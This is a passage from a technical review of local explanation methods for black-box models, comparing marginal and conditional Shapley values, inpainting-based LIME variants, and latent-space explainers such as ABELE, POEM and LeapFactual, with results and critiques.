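But extrapolation doesn't always make a model's predictions erratic. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, and a classifier trained on images with blanked-out patches has learned to classify such images. For a black box, the user usually cannot tell whether predictions on unrealistic neighbours are erratic.

The main dispute is over the first premise. It seems right if the user wants to know how a lender's model treats future applicants. Even then, future inputs may include typing errors, false statements and kinds of applicant missing from the training data. More fundamentally, a probe can be informative about the inputs of interest without resembling them. To separate two causes that normally occur together, experimenters often create conditions that never arise naturally.

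### Two features that always move together

The main objection to using only realistic neighbours is that they may not show which features the black box b uses. b returns an output for every possible input, and the features it uses depend on the whole function, including its outputs off the data manifold. If two features always move together in real data, no realistic neighbour can show which one b uses.

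Suppose b(x) = x₁, and x₂ equals x₁ in every real record. On these records, a linear surrogate gives

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + w₂)x₁

so it matches b perfectly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−4, 5) all have perfect fidelity. Only the first pair describes what b does.

The fitting procedure has to break the tie. Ridge regression, which LIME uses by default for its final fit to images, penalises large squared weights. Writing S for the sum of x₁² over the neighbours, it minimises

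S(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

For a given sum of the weights, the penalty is smallest when they are equal. The solution is w₁ = w₂ = S/(2S + λ), which is almost exactly one half when λ is small, so the unused feature gets half of the credit. The Lasso doesn't help, because it penalises |w₁| + |w₂|, which is the same for every non-negative split of a given sum. The split it chooses may depend on the order of the columns.

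One unrealistic neighbour is enough to determine both weights. Given (1, 0), b returns 1, so w₁ must be 1 and w₂ must be 0.

Exact duplicates are rare, but near-duplicates cause much the same problem. Let x₁ have variance 1 and let x₂ be x₁ plus independent noise. With 1,000 neighbours and λ = 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives weights of about 0.52 on x₁ and 0.48 on x₂, while a standard deviation of 0.1 gives about 0.92 and 0.08. A realistic neighbourhood can separate the effects of two such features only if the data contain a fair number of records in which they differ.

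#### The same result for Shapley values

Most of the debate about realism concerns Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among the players who produced it. Here the players are features, and the total is the difference between b(x) and b's average output. Let v(S) be the average output when only the features in a set S are known. The Shapley value of a feature is the change in v when that feature becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known. With two features, the value for x₂ is

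φ₂ = ½ (v({2}) − v(∅)) + ½ (v({1, 2}) − v({1}))

This leaves open how to fill in the unknown features. Marginal Shapley values draw them from the data while ignoring the known ones, which can produce the impossible 19-year-old. Conditional Shapley values draw them from records that match the known features, which keeps the combination realistic. The two versions agree if the features are independent.

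Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, worked out the duplicated-feature case at x = (1, 1) for two features that are both 0 or both 1 with equal probability.

| | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| v, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v, only x₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| v, only x₂ known | 1 | 0.5 |
| v, both known | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
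| Shapley value of x₂ | 0.25 | 0 |

The conditional version splits the credit equally, as ridge regression does. The two versions differ only in the third row, where the marginal version averages b(1, 1) = 1 with b(0, 1) = 0, even though the record (0, 1) never occurs.

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue on causal grounds that the marginal answer is the correct one. They distinguish an applicant's real income, which has its own causes and effects, from the number in b's income field, which affects only b's output. Setting that number by hand leaves the other fields alone, so they should keep their usual distribution. Observing a high income, by contrast, also changes the rent one expects. The stated target of SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, was conditional values, which it approximated with marginal ones. Janzing and colleagues argue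 that the marginal values should have been the target.

They also tested both versions on linear models, taking the true contribution of feature j to be its coefficient times the difference between xⱼ and its average. The marginal values came closer to this. But this is weak evidence, because that formula is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model, so the test is circular.

Frye and colleagues defend the conditional version. The model b(x) = x₁ and a second model that returns x₂ give the same answer on every real record, yet marginal explanations credit only x₁ in the first and only x₂ in the second. If x₁ is a person's sex and x₂ is another column that reveals it, marginal values give sex no credit in the second model, although that model's outputs differ between men and women exactly as much as the first model's do.

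Frye and colleagues showed this with census data, using two neural networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The networks agreed on 98.5% of the records. The marginal value of sex was zero in one network, while the conditional values were similar for both. Neither result is wrong, because changing only the sex column may not affect that network's output, while men and women may still get different predictions because of the other columns.

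Another of their experiments used 10,000 artificial records with 20 features each. In 99% of the records, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite value. An outlier detector separated the two groups perfectly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the highest scores, but the marginal explanations failed in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two-thirds at the highest. The conditional explanations failed far less often at every noise level.

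Frye and colleagues attribute the errors to uncontrolled behaviour off the manifold. A simpler reading is that mixing a record of zeros with a record of ones creates a genuine outlier, which the detector correctly identifies, but destroys the contrast that the explanation was supposed to measure. The experiment therefore supports using realistic neighbours, but it doesn't show that the model extrapolates badly.

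A third experiment shows most clearly what conditional values measure. Frye and colleagues predicted whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of these features and computed how much each feature added to accuracy. The results matched the conditional values for a single forest trained on all ten features. Conditional values therefore measure how informative a feature is about the outcome, at least when the model is good. Frye and colleagues count this as a strength, but Janzing and colleagues would consider it the defect, since a feature can be informative without the model using it.

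Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that marginal values are true to the model, conditional values are true to the data, and neither is right in general. They fitted a linear model of mortality to a health survey of 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index had a marginal value of zero but a nonzero conditional value, because it correlates with waist circumference and other features that the model did use.

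#### Attempts at a compromise

Conditional values are also hard to compute. Yeh and colleagues point out that simply averaging over matching records in the dataset can give every feature the same Shapley value, whatever b does. This happens when no other record shares any of x's exact values, because x is then the only match as soon as one feature is known, and v equals b(x).

One of Frye and colleagues' solutions uses a variational autoencoder, which learns to represent the data in a latent space. A second encoder receives only the known features and returns a distribution over latent codes. The decoder turns codes from this distribution into complete records. Their other solution trains a network to predict b's output directly from the known features. On handwritten digits, the mean squared error was 0.045 when pixels from other digits replaced the unknown ones, 0.026 with the autoencoder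 and 0.012 with the direct network. Yeh and colleagues object that the autoencoder's samples need not preserve the known features.

Yeh and colleagues propose multiplying the output of the model b by the probability density of the input, so that unlikely inputs have little influence. Taufiq and colleagues reply that this explains the product rather than b. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables and b(x) = exp(x₁²/2), the density cancels the dependence on x₁. The product then depends only on x₂, so x₁ gets a value of zero even though it is the only feature b uses.

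Two of this reply's three authors had argued for marginal values in a paper with Janzing. The reply's method, ManifoldShap, sets the known features by hand, as the marginal version does, but discards the resulting inputs that fall off the manifold. In a test on a function that returns x₁ and ignores x₂, where the two features had a correlation of 0.85, conditional values ranked x₂ first for more than 30% of 500 points, ManifoldShap for 4%, and marginal values for none.

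A larger permitted region moves ManifoldShap closer to the marginal values, and a smaller one makes it less dependent on extrapolation. This compromise works only if the region contains some records in which the features differ. If the two features are exact duplicates, every record in the region has x₁ = x₂, and ManifoldShap gives each feature 0.25, as the conditional version does.

### Which purpose favours which side

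In an audit, unrealistic probes and marginal values show directly whether b uses the sex column. Conditional values are better at revealing other columns that stand in for sex, although Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation check can find these columns too.

People who want to learn about the world have more reason to prefer realistic neighbours. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values.

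An Elastic Net, which adds a ridge penalty to the Lasso and so spreads its weights over correlated genes, did about as well with marginal values. It took seconds to fit, while preparing the conditional values took six hours. If the aim is to learn about the data, it may be easier to train a different model than to explain the existing one differently.

Chen and colleagues favour marginal Shapley values for a rejected loan applicant. They trained a logistic regression on peer-to-peer loans, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them, in order, with their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the features were ranked by marginal values. This was almost guaranteed, because in a model that is linear in the log odds, a feature's marginal value is exactly the change from setting it to its average.

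Applicants also need changes they can make. A 19-year-old cannot acquire 30 years' employment, and a new job may alter income as well as occupation. According to *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), marginal Shapley values leave out such indirect effects. One sensible approach is to use unrealistic probes to find out what b responds to, but to recommend only realistic changes. Identifying realistic changes requires some knowledge of how one feature affects another.

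Current practice leans towards marginal values. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of widely used Shapley software default to them. Sarpong and Commey recommend the same default for tabular data, with conditional values as a supplement when the dependence is structural, for instance when one column is a function of another. However, *shapr* (2025), which presents a package for computing conditional values, warns that marginal values can mislead when features are highly dependent.

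Neither realistic nor unrealistic neighbours clearly help the people who read the explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. No version made their decisions reliably more accurate. Compared with no explanation, conditional values raised the odds of a more confident answer by 58% but did not change the odds of a correct one. The version participants found clearest was one of the less realistic ones, which draws every missing column independently of all the others.

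### Filling image regions by inpainting

Realistic neighbours can come from an inpainting network instead of a latent space. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, use a network called LaMa, which fills gaps in a picture so that they match their surroundings. Their method, LILI, keeps LIME's segments, random switches, weights and regression, but has LaMa fill all the switched-off segments instead of painting each one in its average colour. Each coefficient still belongs to a visible segment, so the explanation is as easy to read as LIME's. A language model can fill gaps in a text in a similar way.

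Lindl and colleagues give an example in which the fill matters. They tried eight rules for choosing a plain replacement colour on a photograph of a sticking plaster. None made the plaster the most important segment, but LILI did.

A good inpainting network can also redraw what was removed. In a photograph of rose hips, removing the segments left slivers of fruit along their edges, and LaMa rebuilt the fruit from them. LILI can therefore widen each gap by a few pixels. When the gaps were eight pixels wider, LaMa filled them with background and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply.

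The table compares LILI with LIME and with LIME-G, an earlier inpainting version that uses the DeepFill network. All three explained the ImageNet classifier InceptionV3.

| | LIME | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real images (FID) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Saliency score, best average | −1.625 | −1.744 | −1.816 |
| Agreement between repeated runs | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| Seconds per explanation | 4.4 | about 9 | about 12 |

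FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the mean and covariance of a network's internal features for two sets of images, and lower is better. Lindl and colleagues computed it from 10,000 photographs and five altered copies of each. LIME-G did worse than plain colours, so using a generator doesn't guarantee realism. LILI's low score is impressive, but FID measures only realism, not whether the hidden objects were removed, so a network that restored every hidden object perfectly would get an excellent score and be useless for explanation.

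The saliency score tests whether the highlighted segments are enough for the classifier. It crops the smallest rectangle around them, enlarges the crop to full size and computes

log(share of the image's area) − log(probability of the class)

with the area share set to at least 0.05. Lower is better. Across 100 images, LILI's best average beat LIME's by 0.19, equivalent to a crop 17% smaller at the same probability. That is a modest gain, since the middle half of the images spanned a range of about 1.1 for either method. It also depends on the widening. Three extra pixels gave LILI's best average, but with eight the average rose to −1.692, which is worse than LIME-G's best. The test itself isn't fully realistic either, because enlarging the crop can distort its proportions.

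LILI takes nearly three times as long as LIME, and its explanations vary slightly more between runs. Lindl and colleagues suspect this is partly because the fill for one segment depends on which others are missing. The fills may also leave out features that b relies on.

Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, used Stable Diffusion, a slower and more powerful image generator, to examine a detector of harbour seals in drone photographs from Glacier Bay, Alaska. Replacing the seals with plausible ice or water ended all detections in 36 of 44 images, so the usual background alone was rarely enough to trigger a detection. Replacing the seals with boats worked less well. Only 20 attempts produced a convincing boat, the detector mistook half of those for seals, and two similar-looking boats could get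 opposite results.

They also pasted the original seals into 15 generated backgrounds, including offices and city streets. The detector missed the seals in only 42 of the 660 composites, or 6.4%. These composites are unrealistic, but they separate the seals from the ice, so they can show whether the detector depends on it. Ordinary photographs from the bay could not show this, because the seals in them always appear with their usual surroundings, much as x₂ always appears with x₁.

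## Sampling neighbours in a latent space: the case of images

Inpainting changes part of a picture and keeps the rest. Methods that sample in a latent space redraw the whole picture, because they decode codes h close to z = E(x) into complete images D(h). The latent neighbourhood of x is the set of these codes with their labels:

N(x) = { (h, b(D(h))) : h is near z }

The black box b labels only the decoded image, and the method attaches this label to the code h. The method now measures distance between codes, which can correct the mismatch between pixel distance and meaning. If one number in the code controls a digit's horizontal position, a small change in that number moves the whole stroke. The shifted 1, which is far from the original in pixels, is then a close neighbour in the latent space.

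The centre of the neighbourhood is D(z), the reconstruction of x, rather than x itself. An autoencoder loses some detail, so b may label x and D(z) differently.

### Weighting, generating and searching

Some methods sample from the latent space, some use it only to measure distances, and others search it for a single image.

| Use of the latent space | Inputs that b labels | What the codes are for | What the user gets |
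|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | Random raw inputs | Measuring how near each input is to x | Coefficients on the original features |
| Generating | Decoded codes | Producing neighbours for a surrogate | Rules about codes, illustrated with images |
| Searching | Decoded codes | Finding a route to another label | One counterfactual |

*ALIME* (Shankaranarayana and Runje, 2019) uses codes to select and weight neighbours. It trains a denoising autoencoder on the black box's training data and draws a large pool of random records from a normal distribution in advance. To explain x, it keeps the n records whose codes are closest to z and gives each a weight of e⁻ᵈ, where d is the distance between its code and z. It then fits a ridge regression to the original columns, so the coefficients are as readable as LIME's. The decoder is not used after training, so b never labels a reconstruction. But the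 pool still contains any unrealistic records that were drawn, and the encoder has to encode them although it was trained only on real ones.

The tests used three small medical tables, with 155 to 699 patients each, and a small neural network as b. ALIME's surrogates fitted b better than LIME's, and their coefficients varied less over ten runs. However, ALIME measures distance in the latent space and also picks the nearest n records from a larger pool, while LIME uses every record it draws. Picking the nearest n by ordinary distance might have given much of the same improvement, but Shankaranarayana and Runje did not test this. *Using Decision Tree as Local Interpretable Model in Autoencoder-based LIME* (2022) keeps ALIME's weights but replaces the linear surrogate with a decision tree.

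Methods that search for a single counterfactual need no surrogate. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, write the usual objective as finding the code h that minimises

loss(h) = L(b(D(h)), target label) + λ · distance(D(z), D(h))

The first term is small when b gives the decoded image the target label. The second keeps that image close to the reconstruction of x, and λ sets the balance between them. Methods such as REVISE (2019) minimise this objective by gradient descent, which requires access to b's internals, and produce one image just across the decision boundary.

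### How ABELE builds an explanation

ABELE (Adversarial Black box Explainer generating Latent Exemplars) is the latent version of LORE that Guidotti and colleagues designed for images. It generates neighbours for a surrogate with an adversarial autoencoder, whose discriminator pushes the codes towards a standard normal distribution. Given a trained autoencoder, ABELE works as follows:

1. Encode x as z.
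2. Breed codes around z with the genetic algorithm from LORE.
3. Discard any code that the discriminator scores below 0.5.
4. Decode the remaining codes and have b label the images.
5. Fit a decision tree that predicts b's label from the numbers in the code.
6. Read the factual and counterfactual rules off the tree, as in LORE.
7. Draw new random codes that satisfy these rules, filter them with the discriminator and decode them. The factual rule yields exemplars and the counterfactual rules yield counter-exemplars.
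8. Compare x with the exemplars, pixel by pixel, to make a saliency map.

The filter in step 3 scores each code by how much it looks like a random draw from the normal distribution. A high score makes a plausible image more likely, but nothing checks the image itself.

The tree's rules have the form "if the second number is above 0.4 and the third is below −0.1, then nine". People can't interpret such a rule, so step 7 turns it into pictures. In one example, the exemplars of a handwritten nine include shapes that are almost fours but still have a closed upper loop. In the counter-exemplars, a gap in the loop changes b's output to "four", and too thin a lower part changes it to "seven". ABELE can also decode points along the straight line from z to the code of a counter-exemplar, which shows the nine gradually changing into a four.

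The value of the saliency map at pixel i is

s[i] = median over all exemplars e of (x[i] − e[i])

Suppose a pixel has brightness 200 in x and 190, 60 and 210 in three exemplars. The differences are 10, 140 and −10, and their median is 10. A median near zero means the exemplars mostly match x at that pixel. Guidotti and colleagues colour such areas yellow and read them as parts that must stay unchanged for b to assign the same label.

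That reading is too strong, because the map shows only where the exemplars resemble x, not what b would do if those pixels changed. The black background around a digit is also yellow on the map, because every exemplar has it. The colours in a LIME map instead show whether a region raises or lowers b's output.

### How ABELE performed

Guidotti and colleagues tested ABELE on three standard image collections, each with ten classes: handwritten digits (MNIST), greyscale pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and small colour photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). For each collection, they explained a random forest and a neural network. They trained the autoencoders on 8,000 of the collection's 10,000 test images and evaluated the explanations on the other 2,000.

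| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in each code | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Accuracy of the random forest | 97% | 87% | 46% |
| Accuracy of the neural network | 99% | 92% | 92% |
| Reconstruction error, training images | 39.80 | 27.41 | 20.26 |
| Reconstruction error, test images | 43.64 | 30.15 | 45.12 |

The reconstruction error is the root mean squared difference between the original and decoded pixels, apparently on the usual scale from 0 to 255. On CIFAR-10 it more than doubles from training to test images, which typically indicates that the autoencoder has overfitted to its 8,000 training photographs. The neighbourhoods of new CIFAR-10 images are therefore centred on poor reconstructions.

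#### Fidelity

ABELE's tree had higher fidelity than LIME's linear surrogate for the random forests on all three collections, but LIME scored slightly higher for the neural networks. ABELE's scores varied much less from image to image for both types of model.

The results support the claim that ABELE's surrogate is more consistent and does better on random forests, which is narrower than Guidotti and colleagues' conclusion that it is more faithful. Each surrogate was also scored on its own neighbours, so the comparison is between a decision tree tested on redrawn images and a linear model tested on images with missing patches.

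#### Coherence and stability

For these tests, Guidotti and colleagues compared the saliency map s of an image x with the map s′ of a similar image x′, using the ratio

‖s′ − s‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

The score for x is the largest ratio among the similar images, so lower is better. For coherence, x′ is another real image with the same label, and for stability it is a copy of x with random black and white specks. The table gives the average scores for the neural networks. "Plain gradient" is the simplest saliency method, which measures how strongly b's output responds to a tiny change in each pixel.

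| | ABELE | LIME | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, MNIST | 0.380 | 1.475 | 0.391 | 0.789 |
| Coherence, Fashion-MNIST | 0.451 | 1.618 | 0.413 | 0.561 |
| Coherence, CIFAR-10 | 0.575 | 1.919 | 0.471 | 0.532 |
| Stability, MNIST | 0.380 | 1.485 | 0.393 | 0.776 |
| Stability, Fashion-MNIST | 0.455 | 1.616 | 0.415 | 0.554 |
| Stability, CIFAR-10 | 0.575 | 1.898 | 0.468 | 0.561 |

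ABELE was far more stable than LIME on every dataset, but the plain gradient was more stable than ABELE on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, integrated gradients and two other gradient-based methods were also more stable than ABELE.

However, gradient methods need access to the internals of a neural network, so they cannot explain a random forest or a model available only through an interface. Among methods that need only b's outputs, ABELE has a clear advantage. For the random forests, its coherence scores were between 0.57 and 0.82, compared with 1.69 to 2.59 for LIME.

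Part of this steadiness comes from the autoencoder. Guidotti and colleagues note that adversarial autoencoders are also used to remove noise from images. A speckled image of a nine and a clean one get similar codes, so their neighbourhoods and maps are similar too. This is desirable if the specks don't affect b's output, but if they do, the similar maps hide that effect.

#### Masking and exemplars

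Another test masked the pixels with the lowest saliency and counted how often b's label stayed the same. On CIFAR-10, ABELE's maps did best with black, grey and white masks. On MNIST, they were among the best with grey and white masks but did poorly with black. Because the MNIST ranking depends on the mask's colour, it is weak evidence about which pixels b uses.

Guidotti and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier in place of human participants to evaluate the exemplars and counter-exemplars. The classifier labels a new image by copying the label of the most similar example it has. With one to four examples, it was more accurate using ABELE's images than using real images picked by two standard selection methods. With more examples, this advantage disappeared and one of the selection methods did better. The result suggests that a few of ABELE's images represent their classes well,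 but it does not show that seeing them helps a person understand b.

### Skin lesions and a study with people

Metta, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) applied ABELE to medical images in *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling*. The data were 25,331 close-up photographs of skin lesions with eight diagnoses, including melanoma and melanocytic naevus, a harmless mole. The black box was a 50-layer neural network. Its balanced accuracy, the share of each class it recognised averaged over the classes, was 0.838 on held-out photographs but only 0.488 on the official test set, possibly because that set also contains lesions that belong to none of the eight classes.

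#### Rebuilding the autoencoder

An adversarial autoencoder trained in the ordinary way failed on these photographs. It suffered from mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of output whatever code it receives. This would ruin a neighbourhood, because different codes would decode to nearly the same picture. Metta and colleagues made several changes:

- They trained the networks first on images of 7 by 7 pixels, then doubled the size five times until it reached 224 by 224. Each new network started from the weights of the previous one, so it learned the coarse structure before the detail.
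- They made it a denoising autoencoder and also added noise to what the discriminator received.
- They let the discriminator look at whole batches, so that it could reject a batch whose members were too similar.
- They enlarged the training set with altered copies of the photographs, because some diagnoses are rare.

The final autoencoder encoded each image as 256 numbers. Its reconstruction error was 0.08 for the most common diagnosis and 0.24 for the rarest, presumably on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. It therefore produces the least accurate images for rare lesions, where a doctor might most want to check the classifier's answer.

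The longer codes also bring back the concentration of distances. If the codes follow the standard normal distribution used as the training target, the distance between two random codes averages about 2.7 for codes of four numbers and 22.6 for codes of 256. The standard deviation is about 1.0 in both cases, so it falls from 36% of the average distance to 4%. Low intrinsic dimension does not prevent this, because the adversarial training encourages the codes to fill all 256 dimensions.

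One explanation was for a photograph that b labelled as a naevus. Of every 100 neighbours, 41 got the same label, 26 were labelled benign keratosis, 18 were labelled basal cell carcinoma, and the rest got one of two other diagnoses. The factual rule had six conditions on six of the 256 numbers. Under one counterfactual rule, the label changed to basal cell carcinoma if number 7 was at most −1.01. Metta and colleagues acknowledge that such rules give a person no accessible information, and their interface shows only images: the original with a saliency map, four exemplars and one counter-exemplar.

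#### The user study

Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Dermatological Diagnostics*, report a survey of 156 people, about a quarter of whom had studied medicine or dermatology. It had ten cases, each with four tasks:

1. Choose between two diagnoses for an unlabelled photograph, with two exemplars and two counter-exemplars as help.
2. Look at another photograph with b's diagnosis and rate one's confidence in that diagnosis from 0 to 100.
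3. Rate it again after seeing ABELE's explanation.
4. Rate how much the exemplars and counter-exemplars helped.

In the sixth case b's diagnosis was wrong, and the explanation supported the wrong diagnosis. The participants did not know this.

On the first task, participants chose correctly 82% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Those with medical training were right in 91% of cases and the others in 79%. But no comparison group saw the photographs without explanations, so the survey cannot show how much of the success was due to ABELE, especially among people who already knew what a melanoma looks like.

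Participants' average confidence in b's diagnoses rose from 67.7 to 77.1 after the explanations, and it rose in eight of the ten cases. The largest rise, of about 22%, came in the sixth case. Participants had rightly doubted this diagnosis more than any other before they saw the explanation, which then removed much of their doubt.

Metta and colleagues present the general rise in confidence as a success, but the sixth case suggests that realistic pictures make a diagnosis more convincing whether or not it is correct. This does not prove that ABELE misdescribed b, because an explanation can be faithful to a model that is wrong. Ideally, though, a faithful explanation of a mistake would help a doctor notice it. The survey included only one wrong case, which is reason for concern but not enough to measure the effect.

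Medical participants' confidence averaged 78 before the sixth case, fell to 56 during it, and recovered only to 64 afterwards. Among all participants, confidence returned almost to its earlier level. People over 55 started with low confidence, and the explanations lowered it further. Both experts and non-experts found the exemplars more helpful than the counter-exemplars.

#### Saliency maps and the layout of the codes

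Metta and colleagues also compared saliency maps on 200 photographs. The deletion test removes pixels from most to least important and measures how b's performance falls, so a smaller area under the curve is better. ABELE scored 0.461, LORE 0.711 and LIME 0.736. The insertion test adds pixels instead, and a larger area is better. ABELE scored 0.748, LORE 0.471 and LIME 0.417. ABELE has an advantage in resolution because it scores single pixels, while the other two score whole segments.

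Finally, they tested whether the latent space separates the diagnoses. They compressed the codes to two dimensions with multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve the distances between points, and trained a random forest on the result. It distinguished melanoma from benign keratosis with 85.6% accuracy and melanoma from naevus with 78.5%. Naevi outnumber melanomas by nearly three to one in these data, so if the test kept those proportions, always answering "naevus" would be right about three-quarters of the time, only slightly less often than the random forest.

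### POEM: preparing explanations in advance

ABELE is slow because it repeats the breeding, decoding and labelling for every new image. In *Explainable AI in Time-Sensitive Scenarios*, Russo, Metta and colleagues (2025) measured average times of roughly four to six minutes per explanation, even for small greyscale images. Their method, POEM (Prefetched Offline Explanation Model), does most of this computation in advance by running ABELE on up to 5,000 images and storing the code, neighbourhood and decision tree of each.

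When a new image x arrives, POEM looks for the stored image t with the closest code that meets three conditions:

- b gives x and t the same label.
- The code of x lies inside the region covered by t's neighbourhood.
- The codes of x and t follow the same path through t's tree.

If t fails, POEM tries the next closest image. If none qualifies, it runs ABELE on x and adds the result to the store.

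The table shows the results for the neural networks with 5,000 stored explanations. EMNIST is a collection of handwritten letters with 26 classes.

| | Share of images with a stored match | POEM, seconds | ABELE, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.8% | 15.2 | 230.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.4% | 12.8 | 281.8 |
| EMNIST | 72.2% | 50.8 | 298.6 |

Across all models and datasets, POEM cut explanation time by 83% to 96.5%. Letters benefited least because 5,000 stored explanations provide fewer than 200 per class, compared with 500 for digits. Storing ten times as many explanations raised the match rate on MNIST from 88.0% to 95.8%, but did not make the average explanation faster.

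Preparing 5,000 explanations at 230 seconds each takes about 13 days of computing if they are run one after another, and the time saved on later requests makes up for this only after about 5,400 of them. This may be worthwhile for a hospital, since nobody waits during the preparation. Russo and colleagues also mention self-driving vehicles as an application, but 13 seconds is still far too slow for that.

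POEM also changes how the images are made. For exemplars, it draws each number in the code from a normal distribution cut off at the limits set by the factual rule. It makes ten times as many images as the user asked for, keeps only those that b gives the same label as x, and shows the ones farthest from x. This gives the user a sense of how much an image can vary without changing its label.

POEM builds counter-exemplars from the code of x itself. Suppose the code is (0.8, −0.34, 0.58, −0.13) and a counterfactual rule requires the third number to be at least 0.60. POEM sets it to 0.64, decodes the result and classifies it with b. If the label has not changed, POEM tries 0.68, then 0.72, and so on, stopping after at most 40 steps. A counter-exemplar found this way therefore stays close to x, and b has already given it a different label.

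The discriminator's scores for real MNIST digits had a mean of only 0.349 and a median of 0.310, so ABELE's threshold of 0.5 would probably have rejected most of them. Russo and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.35, but this is still above the median, so more than half of the real digits would fail. The filter may therefore exclude many ordinary images along with the implausible ones.

Explanations from POEM are more repeatable than ABELE's, because the same image always leads to the same stored tree. But that tree describes b around t, so using it to explain x depends on the three conditions. Russo and colleagues tested speed and saliency maps but did not test how often the stored tree agrees with b near x. They leave a user study to future work.

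Some of POEM's counter-exemplars look wrong. In one, b predicts "T-shirt" for an image that a person would call trousers. This occurs because POEM stops as soon as b's prediction changes, which can happen before the image becomes a convincing T-shirt.

### LeapFactual: separating the class from everything else

Cao and colleagues trace such unconvincing counterfactuals to how latent spaces are organised. They divide the content of an image into class-related information c and residual information r. In an image of a handwritten digit, c is the digit's identity and r is the handwriting style. An ideal counterfactual changes c but not r, so that a slanted, thick 9 becomes a slanted, thick 7.

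In an ordinary autoencoder the code mixes c and r, and Cao and colleagues call the resulting space flattened. The space is continuous, so a search can move gradually from one class to another, but each step tends to change the style as well. The target class may also be far away, with other classes in between and almost no gradient to follow. A search that reaches it usually stops just past b's boundary, and if that boundary is misplaced, the image there may not look like the target class.

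The alternative is to give the generator b's label as a separate input, so that the code only needs to hold r and the label can be switched while the code stays the same. But the classes are disconnected in this structured space, so a method can jump from a 9 to a 7 but cannot stop near the boundary between them. The generator also needs retraining for every new black box.

#### Lifting and landing

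LeapFactual connects the two kinds of space with flow matching, a technique that trains a network to move points from one distribution to another. Here the network moves random points from a normal distribution to the codes of images that b assigns to class c. Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a random point z₀ from the normal distribution, the code z₁ of an image with label c, and a time t between 0 and 1.
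2. Compute the point (1 − t)·z₀ + t·z₁, which lies on the straight line between the two.
3. Train the network v to output the velocity z₁ − z₀ at that point, given t and c.

Many of these lines cross, so the network learns an average velocity at each point. Following these velocities transforms the normal distribution into the distribution of codes for class c.

After training, LeapFactual runs the flow backwards from the code of x with the current label, a step Cao and colleagues call lifting. Since the codes of every class flow back to the same normal distribution, the lifted point should keep the style but not the class. They argue that, with ideal training, the information lost is exactly the class information. LeapFactual then runs the flow forwards with the target label to add the new class, which they call landing.

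A full lift and landing replaces the class completely. To get a counterfactual near the boundary, LeapFactual uses blending, which takes many partial steps, for example a tenth of the full movement each time, and checks b's label after each one. An optional second stage, injection, continues after b predicts the target label and makes each landing step larger than the lifting step, which pushes the image deeper into the target class.

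The method needs only b's labels, not its gradients. But "class information" means whatever varies with those labels in the data. If b assigns "cow" mostly to photographs with grass, the flow may well add grass along with the cow, even if grass has no effect on b's output.

#### Results

Cao and colleagues first compared LeapFactual with a latent search and a conditional generator on Morpho-MNIST, a version of MNIST with tools for measuring a digit's shape. The errors in the table are relative differences between the counterfactual and the reconstruction of the original, so a lower error means a smaller change.

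| | Latent search | Conditional generator | LeapFactual | LeapFactual with injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share that get the target label | 82.8% | 94.2% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| Error in area | 0.248 | 0.256 | 0.167 | 0.230 |
| Error in length | 0.247 | 0.300 | 0.213 | 0.273 |
| Error in stroke thickness | 0.172 | 0.086 | 0.081 | 0.090 |

LeapFactual had the best success rate and similarity. Injection added little to the success rate and lost much of the advantage in similarity. Using the reconstruction as the reference also leaves out any detail lost in encoding x.

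The second experiment used about 18,000 photographs of galaxies of ten shapes. Cao and colleagues trained a weak classifier on a fifth of the training data and a strong one on all of it, reaching accuracies of about 81% and 85% respectively. They generated counterfactuals for the weak classifier and ran both classifiers on them.

Without injection, the weak classifier gave the target label to 98% of the counterfactuals, but the strong one gave that label to only 47%. More than half of the images had therefore crossed the weak classifier's boundary without being classified as the target by the better model. After 25 injection steps, the figures were 96% and 82%. The images also moved further from the originals, with structural similarity (1 for identical images) falling from 0.86 to 0.74.

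Cao and colleagues then added the counterfactuals to the weak classifier's training data, using the target labels as ground truth. Accuracy fell from 81.1% to 79.7% with the plain counterfactuals and rose to 82.4% with the injected ones. They had used the strong classifier to choose the injection settings, so this gain did not come entirely from the small training set.

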